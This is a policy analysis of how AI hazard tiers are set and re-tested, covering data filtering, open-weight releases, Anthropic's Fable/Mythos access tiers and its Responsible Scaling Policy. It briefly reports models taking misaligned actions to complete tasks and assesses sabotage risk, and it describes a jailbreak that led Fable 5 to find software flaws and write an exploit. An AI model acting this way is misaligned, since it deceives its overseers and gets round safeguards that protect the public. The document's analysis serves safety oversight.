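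Circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text, made it harder for models to use the abstracts. But no defence or combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A developer that wants to give a filtered model a lower tier should therefore test it against both at once.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss achieved much less. The company removed some hazardous material and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Yet gpt-oss-120b did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend on how developers do it. They also doubt that filtering suits hacking, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

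Newer methods may resist fine-tuning for longer. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. To match an unfiltered model's performance, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning data as with filtering alone. That result comes from a 1-billion-parameter model, less than a hundredth the size of gpt-oss-120b. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies removing individual words and word fragments, since unwanted passages often appear in otherwise useful documents.

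Nobody knows how well these methods will work in the largest models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites an encouraging study in which filtering reduced unwanted abilities more in larger models, but the largest model in that study had only 1.8 billion parameters. A model that reasons well enough might also work out some of what its developer removed.

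### Open-weight releases in 2026

At least one other developer, the American company Thinking Machines, has adopted OpenAI's method. It released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes internal tests, tests by four outside organisations and a fine-tuning study meant to find the worst case, in which the company trained away the model's refusals. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models posed.

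The company recommends releasing powerful models in stages. A developer might first give access to selected defenders, then offer the public a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and publish the weights only if the evidence from these stages supports it. The fine-tuning stage helps the developer assess the model's tier because it can watch what outsiders manage to do while it can still revoke their access. Thinking Machines skipped some of these stages with Inkling. The full weights were available on launch day, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), while those of the smaller Inkling-Small were to follow after testing. Axios also reports that the company used data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5, in Inkling's final training phase, so someone modifying the model could do the same.

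It is less clear whether any developer has changed an open-weight model's rating because of what outsiders did with it. OpenAI's card for gpt-oss-120b gives the August 2025 assessment and mentions no later one. The fine-tuning of Evo 2, a biological model, is an example of a modification that might justify reassessment. Its developers had trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers fine-tuned it on those genomes and improved some abilities that could be used for harm as well as good. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* adds that nobody knows how well an unfiltered Evo 2 would have performed, so the experiment can't show how much protection the filter gave.

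### Should only the added risk count?

OpenAI and Thinking Machines relied partly on marginal risk, the increase in risk compared with models that people can already download. If an attacker can get an equally capable model elsewhere, withholding a new one prevents little harm. Withholding it also deprives researchers, defenders and small companies of a model they could inspect and adapt. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b's score. OpenAI had not fine-tuned those existing models, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

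One objection to judging each release by how much risk it adds is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose High starts at 60 points on a test and the best open-weight model scores 48. If six developers in turn each release a model 2 points better than the last, each can say that it added very little, but the sixth model reaches High. The American rule for nuclear plants has the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues accept this objection and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

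Marginal risk also depends on when a developer measures it. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b generally did better than DeepSeek R1, the strongest open-weight model when SecureBio began its work. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out before OpenAI finished, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned model. So the marginal risk of releasing gpt-oss-120b fell within weeks, although the model was no less capable.

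Benchmark scores can also understate the increase. A model that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune could let more people use an existing capability. Thinking Machines therefore considered whether Inkling's accessibility, customisability and ability to handle images and sound would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

Marginal risk is reasonable to consider when deciding whether to release a model, but it should not lower the model's tier. If several open-weight models could already help a novice make a biological weapon, another one with the same ability would add little risk, but it would still belong in the High tier.

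## Claude Fable and Mythos: one model with two levels of access

OpenAI had to assume that anyone could strip the safeguards from gpt-oss-120b. The developer of a hosted model can offer the public a restricted version and selected customers a less restricted one. Anthropic does this with its most capable models, calling the public version Claude Fable and the less restricted one Claude Mythos.

The first of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, went to a small group of companies and security teams in April 2026 under Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. The public version arrived less than three months after the Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

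On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for everyone and Mythos 5 for Glasswing members. Both run on the same weights, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says that only the safeguards differ. Fable's most important safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each conversation. When a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to also catch some harmless requests, and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions.

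### The order of 12 June

Three days later the US government issued an export control, effective immediately, that ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The order came at 5:21 pm in Washington, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026), whose script was sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

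| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to a small number of Glasswing members |
| 12 June | The government bars foreign nationals, and Anthropic cuts off everyone | The same |
| 26 June | Still unavailable | The government approves access for a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | The government lifts the controls |
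| 1 July | Public access returns | Access is back for the approved organisations, and talks about other partners continue |

The government's letter contained no details of its concern. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

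Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All the models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 from the bottom of Anthropic's range, could write the same exploit. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no capability unique to Fable 5.

This argument from marginal risk shows that weaker models could match Fable 5 on the code in Amazon's report. It is much weaker evidence of what Fable 5 would have produced under the same jailbreak on harder code, where a stronger model's advantage would matter more. Most of the public evidence also comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in getting the model back.

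Before access returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also interrupts harmless requests during routine programming more often. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to future models and to warn it quickly about serious jailbreaks.

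Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #76*. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but it objected that this order did not follow a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI made a similar complaint in late June, after the government asked it to stagger the release of GPT-5.6.

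Nothing in these accounts suggests that the weights changed between 9 June and 1 July. A safeguard failed and Anthropic repaired it, so there was no reason to change a tier based on the model's capabilities. Access to Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was restored first. That makes sense if officials were judging the users as well as the model, because its users were known organisations in the United States.

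### How serious is a jailbreak?

Neither developers nor governments had an agreed way to decide whether the Amazon report justified withdrawing a model. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria, in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already widely available.
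- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how much skill and how many attempts an attacker needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone can obtain the technique.

The scores can change while the jailbreak stays the same. The capability gain shrinks as other models improve, and discoverability rises if somebody posts the technique online. Scores, like hazard tiers, should therefore include the date they were assigned.

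The most serious kind of jailbreak is a universal one, which lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Nobody had found one for Fable 5 by 30 June, although participants in an external bug bounty had searched for more than 1,000 hours before launch. AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. Anthropic expects people to find universal jailbreaks eventually.

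### The same weights in November

Anthropic has kept the two-level arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes the latest pair as the same underlying model. The public can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 at the same price per token.

In practice there are more than two versions. On 6 October Anthropic divided its Cyber Verification Program, through which security teams apply for access, into three levels. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that existing Glasswing members would move to the Specialized Access level. Life scientists apply through a separate programme. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code.

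| Way to reach the model | Who can use it | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | The public | Flagged security requests normally go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology requests to Opus 5 |
| Mythos 5.2 for security | Vetted security teams | Fewer blocks on security work, depending on the level of access |
| Mythos 5.2 for life sciences | Vetted researchers | Fewer blocks on biology |
| Claude Security | Business customers | The product returns a vulnerability or a suggested repair, and refuses to carry out attacks |

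The last row is based on eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits*, which describes the product when it ran on Mythos 5.

The safeguards make little difference on most work. In a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. On CyScenarioBench, a test of offensive security skills, Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and gives no score for Fable 5.2. Anthropic reported at the launch of Fable 5 that the classifiers stopped that model from making any progress on offensive tasks.

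### Grading the weights or the configuration

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same hazard tier if a tier describes only the weights, but their tiers can differ if it describes a configuration, meaning the weights together with their safeguards, tools and permitted users.

Anthropic grades the capability of the weights and then sets safeguards for each product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same weights. Anthropic tested chemical and biological risk on Mythos 5.1, and ran some of the tests on an earlier version trained without the usual refusals. It treated the model as having reached its first threshold, CB-1, which covers significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, which covers replacing the rare experts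 needed to develop new weapons.

Anthropic nevertheless restricted access to research biology in Fable 5.1, as it had in Fable 5. This acts as a safety buffer, because the public version has stronger protection than the model's tier requires, but outsiders can't tell how large the buffer is. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the November model did not reach CB-2 but asked what test result would have put it there.

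Safety engineering offers a precedent for grading the configuration. The pressure display in the chemical plant needed a higher integrity level once engineers connected it to a valve, although its code had not changed. A model likewise poses less risk to the public if it hands dangerous requests to a weaker model than if it answers them. A developer that graded only the weights would have to withhold Fable from the public or treat it as no safer than Mythos. Anthropic estimates that waiting for more precise biology safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months.

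More events also count as changes when the hazard tier is based on the model's configuration. Suppose a security company with 40 analysts moves from Fable to Mythos. The weights stay the same, but anyone who steals an analyst's password can now use the less restricted version without a jailbreak. Before approving the move, Anthropic would need to know how the company protects its accounts and what systems it will connect to the model.

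Monitoring is part of the configuration too. In June Anthropic required business customers to let it keep their Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It later relaxed this requirement while it prepares a system that stores the data with the customer. In the meantime, eligible security customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would not keep their data can continue that agreement for Mythos 5.2. These customers have fewer blocks and less monitoring, so an assessor should consider the two together, as the FDA expects for planned changes to a medical device.

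### Letting the public look for software flaws

On 1 September Anthropic began to let the public version search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, according to its announcement *Made with Fable 5.1*. This was close to what had led to the June order. The classifiers still redirect penetration testing (trial attacks on a live system) and the scanning of compiled programs for flaws. Users of Anthropic's coding product could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security safeguards.

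A change impact analysis would first separate two changes made on the same day. The first was new weights, whose capabilities needed new tests regardless of any change to the classifiers. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with the security safeguards off and found the strongest cyber capabilities of any model it had released, but still placed the model in the lower risk category of its compliance framework. The second was a configuration change that let anyone with a program's source code use Fable to look for flaws in it.

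Opus 5 already allowed this kind of search, so an attacker gains the flaws that Fable 5.1 finds and Opus 5 misses. The attacker still needs an exploit, which Fable 5.1 should refuse to help with, but they can take the flaw to another model. In June, every model Anthropic tested could write the one exploit in Amazon's report, so blocking exploit help in Fable 5.1 may give little protection when the exploit is easy to write.

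An assessor could measure this by giving Fable's findings to the best freely available model. Suppose Opus 5 finds 20 serious flaws in a set of programs, Fable 5.1 finds 50, and the freely available model can write working exploits for 10% of the flaws it is given. Switching from Opus 5 to Fable 5.1 would raise the number of working exploits from 2 to 5, even if Fable wrote none of them. Defenders would get the same 50 findings, so the effect on safety would also depend on how quickly they fixed the flaws.

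The next step is to re-examine the safeguards. As a safety margin, Anthropic's classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak reaches only those. Anthropic believes the Amazon technique reached only requests within this margin. Allowing searches for flaws removes part of the old margin, so the next minor jailbreak might reach something worse. Anthropic says it widened the margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable. It tested the new safeguards itself, commissioned tests from two outside organisations and found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity.

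The public configuration could then move to a higher tier, or stay in the same tier with a record of why the added risk is acceptable. The change to the classifiers would not affect the tier of the weights.

Anthropic had already loosened a safeguard without releasing a new model. In August it rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier, consulted experts, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. Biology requests then went to the weaker model about 85% less often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) does not give the share of dangerous requests that the new classifier misses, which outsiders would need to judge the change.

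### When safeguards fail or weights leak

The main objection to grading by configuration is that the configuration may not last. A universal jailbreak would in effect turn Fable into Mythos for anyone who had it. The developer of a hosted model can respond, as Anthropic did in June, but until it does, the public can use capabilities that graders assumed were out of reach when they set the configuration's tier.

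Theft would be worse, because Fable's classifiers are separate systems that a thief with the weights would not have to run. Anthropic would have no more control over the stolen copy than OpenAI has over gpt-oss-120b. Distillation could also spread part of the model's ability without anyone stealing the weights. Fable's classifiers are meant to detect it, but the Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities through almost 29 million exchanges.

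A developer can deal with this objection by assigning a tier to the weights and a separate grade to each configuration. The tier would determine how well to guard the weights against theft and how strong the safeguards must be, while the grade would determine who may use that configuration and for what. A low grade for Fable could not justify weaker security for the weights, because the same weights run Mythos.

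Vetted security teams will build their own scaffolds and may get Mythos to do more than Anthropic's testers did. If they do, Anthropic should reconsider the tier of the weights, and then check whether Fable's safeguards are still strong enough, since Fable uses the same model.

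## Anthropic's rules for re-testing its models, 2023 to 2026

If security teams got more out of Mythos than Anthropic's testers did, Anthropic would need a rule for when to test the weights again. It has had written rules since September 2023, in a voluntary document called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, that Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework and that 11 others have since adopted similar ones. The early versions of the policy set numerical triggers for new tests, but the July 2026 version has a schedule of public reports instead.

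### Three months and a sixfold buffer

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) graded its models by AI Safety Level (ASL), a scale based loosely on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It classed Claude 2 as ASL-2, meaning the model showed early signs of dangerous capabilities but was too unreliable to add much risk. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

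The definition allowed for later improvement. A model belonged in ASL-3 if it already had such a capability, or if someone could bring it out with post-training techniques that cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Most of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey would fit within that limit. But Anthropic could count only the techniques it knew about when it ran the tests, so it also needed a rule for re-testing.

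Anthropic promised to run new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both raw training computation and better algorithms. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Between tests it relied on a safety buffer. It aimed for its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute that would make a model dangerous.

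Suppose the danger starts at 600 units of effective compute, so the warning comes at 100. A model in training passes its test at 99 units. The next test comes at 396 units, well past the warning but still below 600.

The buffer also gives a released model some protection against later enhancements. If Anthropic released the model at 99 units, enhancements worth a factor of 5 or 10 would raise it to 495 or 990 units, respectively. This calculation treats effective compute and compute-equivalent gain as the same unit, which is only roughly right. Judging by the gains in the survey, the buffer might absorb one modest enhancement, but not a large one or several combined.

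Version 1.0 included a rule for a released model that turned out to be more capable than its tests had shown. If the model could pass the ASL-3 tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check whether any existing use amounted to an emergency. In an emergency, it would quickly add the minimum safeguards needed to keep serving existing customers. Because of the buffer, Anthropic expected that it would usually not need to withdraw the model.

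### A deadline missed by three days

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to the policy. In the entry for October 2024 it listed four ways in which it had fallen short of the rules during the first year:

- It had finished its latest tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the tasks in its autonomy tests without amending the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
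- Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers.
- In one domain it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict capabilities with enough confidence.

The three days hardly matter. The missing techniques are more serious because the three-month tests were meant to catch the gains such techniques bring, and choosing among many answers had produced one of the larger gains in the survey. Anthropic believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models and judged that none of the four lapses had done more than minimal harm to safety. It did not publish re-run tests with that judgement.

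Version 2.0, which took effect the same month, doubled the interval to six months. Anthropic said the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often instead of improving the tests. It also dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1% of computation on elicitation because, it said, specific methods go out of date and nobody yet knew how large a buffer should be.

Two thorough tests a year may well reveal more than four hurried ones. But an enhancement published just after a test then has twice as long to spread before the company has to measure its effect.

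### Six months of accumulated improvements

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, took effect on 14 May 2025 and kept the six-month rule. Anthropic first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if automated tests in dangerous fields showed a fourfold rise in effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompts and scaffolds, had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment at any time. Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment and decide on safeguards within about a month.

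The second trigger was based on calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for the effect of these methods. Effective compute would have been hard to use for this, since Anthropic planned to track it during pretraining, before anyone fine-tunes the model or builds a scaffold for it.

An appendix to the policy nevertheless gives a rough idea of what six months might be worth. Anthropic informally estimated there that post-training enhancements were equivalent to multiplying training computation by about 3 each year. If that growth is steady:

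gain in six months = 3^(1/2) ≈ 1.7

At the same rate, enhancements would take about 15 months to add up to a factor of 4, the size of the other trigger, so six months was a cautious interval for steady progress. Enhancements don't arrive steadily, though. Epoch AI's central estimate for reasoning training was a factor of about 10, more than two years of average progress in one step. If a step like that came in the month after a test, the calendar rule wouldn't require a new test for another five months.

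The calendar rule mattered most for models that had finished training. Anthropic multiplied its figure of 3 by estimates for larger training runs (4.2 times a year) and better algorithms (2.8 times a year), which gave a total increase of about 35 times a year for the best models. A developer keeping up with that trend would reach a fourfold rise in less than five months anyway. An older model gets no further training, so only the calendar rule would trigger a re-test.

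It is less clear whether each older model would then have been tested separately. The policy covered "both new and existing models, as needed", but its standard of comparison was the last fully assessed model. While all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2, testing only the newest was sensible, because if the most capable model stayed below the threshold with the latest techniques, the weaker ones almost certainly did too. Once the newest model moves up a level, its result no longer shows that the weaker models are below the threshold.

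### What a comprehensive assessment had to show

To keep a model at ASL-2 under version 2.2, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It had to identify the most likely and most serious ways someone could use the model to cause harm, and run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Two further requirements, on elicitation and forecasting, dealt with improvements.

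The testers had to assume that somebody might jailbreak the model or steal its weights. They therefore tested versions without the safety training that could make the model refuse tasks it was able to do. At a minimum, they fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. They also had to consider the scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompts that a realistic attacker could use.

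Anthropic left a safety margin in case someone modified the model through the company's own fine-tuning service or stole it in the months after the test. The margin covered techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. OpenAI assumed a much stronger attacker when it tested gpt-oss-120b a few months later. The difference is reasonable as long as Anthropic keeps its weights secure, because an attacker would first have to steal them.

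Anthropic also had to forecast how far the widely available techniques might improve, and how the model would score on the same tasks by the next round of tests. It called these forecasts informal and described the questions behind them as open research. Because Anthropic set no minimum headroom, outsiders could not check whether it had left enough. But this also let it adjust the headroom for each hazard, which a fixed factor of 6 did not allow.

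### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below that threshold. Anthropic foresaw that it might spend a substantial period unable to either demonstrate a danger or rule it out.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, including classifiers to block help with biological weapons, as well as stronger security for the model's weights. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic had concluded that it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, but it had not established that Opus 4 had this ability. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the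 risk was high.

Customers may therefore have had requests blocked to guard against a danger that didn't exist. But a developer that waits for proof may first learn of a danger from an attack. The burden of proof also matters for outdated tiers, because evidence about a model's limits weakens as tools improve. A developer that has to show its model is safe must keep renewing that evidence, while one that has to act only on proof of danger can keep relying on an old test.

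Anthropic found the same standard harder to apply to AI research. Version 2.2 had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. Instead of treating Opus 4.6 as over the threshold, as it had with Opus 4, Anthropic published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. It had promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the report met some of the requirements that crossing the threshold would have triggered. Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy and dropped the threshold.

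### Reports in place of triggers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic had amended it four times by July. Under version 3.4 (2026), the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models that could pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, through automated research or the models' own misconduct.

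For every model, Anthropic must present its test results and other evidence, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain any noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report.

Between risk reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. For an internal model, it must do so within 30 days of concluding that the model poses significantly greater risks. The separate risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic gave to Project Glasswing in April, appears to be an example. In it, Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

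The table compares what the three versions require when a released model might have become more capable.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in effective compute that requires new tests | Fourfold | Fourfold | None set |
| Time limit | Tests every three months | Comprehensive tests after six months of accumulated improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months |
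| Margin for later improvement | Sixfold buffer | Headroom of no fixed size | None set |
| How hard testers must try | Close to the best techniques Anthropic knows | As hard as a realistic attacker, with safety training removed | Significant effort, with no method set |
| If tests can't rule out the danger | A warning from a test is enough to require safeguards or a pause in training | Treat the model as over the threshold | Explain the evidence and the remaining risk |
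| If a released model needs more protection than it has | Stop sales to new customers and review existing uses | Add interim safeguards, or replace the model with a weaker one | No specific procedure |

The main gain for an older model that improves through use is that every Risk Report covers it as long as the public can use it, even if nothing has triggered a test. Outsiders can also see Anthropic's reasoning. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could decide that a model was not "notably more capable" and do no further testing.

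The longest delay is about seven months, as it was under version 2.2, which allowed six months for improvements to accumulate and one for the tests. If somebody publishes a powerful new scaffold the day after a report's coverage date, that report may come out a month later without covering the scaffold, and the next report may come six months after that.

Under version 3.4, an older model is no longer assured of a new test. Outside its list of past changes, this version does not mention elicitation or post-training enhancements. Anthropic may analyse similar models together and does not have to repeat an old model's tests with newer tools. The extra analyses between reports would not guarantee a new test either, because they depend on a model being more capable than all the others. A two-year-old model with a new scaffold could become much more dangerous than its last assessment suggested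 and still be weaker than the latest release.

The first Risk Report, from February 2026, suggests that older models may get little space. Each analysis has a featured model. In the analysis of automated research, the part on "Models other than the featured model" begins on the same page as three other parts, so it is at most a page long. That may be enough if the featured model is more capable than the others and has the same safeguards, but it would not be enough for an older model that customers can fine-tune, or that has weaker safeguards because Anthropic once judged it harmless.

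### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

The old policy committed Anthropic to holding back models until it had adequate safeguards. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This argument, which has little to do with re-testing, was its main reason for rewriting the policy. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also says that it can't specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models had proved too rigid.

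Another reason, as Williams and Freund summarise the argument, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. This incentive would be especially strong for a released model, since finding that customers can do more with it than expected could mean restricting or withdrawing a product they already pay for. A company in that position also has some reason not to look very hard for such capabilities.

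Version 3 weakens that incentive, but partly by requiring less of the company after a bad result. Anthropic still commits to at least ASL-3 protections for any model that could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. For more advanced dangers, a worse assessment might lead only to a more candid report.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without being as open. They also say that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's promises because it let a conditional commitment to pause look like a binding one. They are still fairly positive overall, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and would rather it state its limits honestly than make a promise it would not keep.

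Criticism of self-reporting matters more for older models. Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. The policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can also request a review. An outdated assessment of an ordinary older model would not meet the conditions for a required review.

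Anthropic has voluntarily invited outside reviews. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the February report's section on automated research and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR then prepared an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines discussed there. Outside reviewers can evidently get an assessment reopened, at least when Anthropic has asked for the review.

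Weak rules on later improvement are not peculiar to Anthropic, as the independent grading in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July. The report raised the risk rating for "misalignment in high-stakes settings" from "very low" to "low". This category covers the risk that a model with access to important systems, such as those Anthropic uses to build its next models, does something harmful that nobody asked for and makes a later catastrophe more likely. Misuse of a model by people is a separate risk.

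According to the investment site Webull, Anthropic had seen its models take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations had added to its uncertainty. Anthropic had three such incidents of its own. According to a letter to the company from members of Congress (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

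Periodic reports can miss recent findings. The search began eight days after the coverage date, so a report limited strictly to that date would have omitted the search's results. Anthropic may include later information, but the policy does not guarantee that this information is complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed how much the company had revealed but thought a month was a long time between the coverage date and publication.

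*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document, reports that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons rose along with the misalignment rating, though neither rose above "low". The weapons rating rose because of a gap in the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic had introduced with Claude Opus 4. The classifiers did not run on conversations with the company's contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic had raised the tier on the day of release, but for eleven months part of the model's use lacked the protection that the tier required.

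Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Models now score so well on these tests that they no longer measure further improvement. This weakens any re-testing schedule, because a saturated test repeated every three months would give the same result however much a model had improved.

These three changes in the ratings, or in confidence in them, resulted from conduct during tests, a missing safeguard and tests that were no longer useful. None resulted from finding that an older model could do more with new tools. Anthropic's log of policy changes up to May 2026 also doesn't mention a released model moving up a level because of later enhancements, although the log mainly records amendments. Either this has not happened or Anthropic has not looked for it in a way that outsiders can see.

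In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic accepts that a developer's argument that the risk of sabotage is low may at first rely heavily on what its models cannot do. Better scaffolds and longer runs can invalidate such an argument. If Anthropic's staff connect an existing model to more of the company's systems and let it work unsupervised for longer, the argument gets weaker, but version 3.4 does not require anyone to recheck the argument before the next report is due.

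## Compute thresholds for modified models in EU and US law

Anthropic wrote its re-testing rules for its own models and can change them at any time. Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible when one company modifies a model that another built. In both the European Union and California, responsibility depends largely on how much computation the training used.

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the EU market. Every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, and most must also document the model for authorities and business customers. Providers of models "with systemic risk", the most advanced class, must also evaluate the model, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs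 in this class if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. It does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

### The one-third rule

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of a significant change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

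If a company can't find out or estimate how much computation went into training the original model, it should use a threshold of one third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk, and one third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission normally treats a language model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP. The table shows the thresholds for two hypothetical models.

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the training computation | Threshold if it does not |
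|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 FLOP, with systemic risk | 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^24 FLOP, without systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

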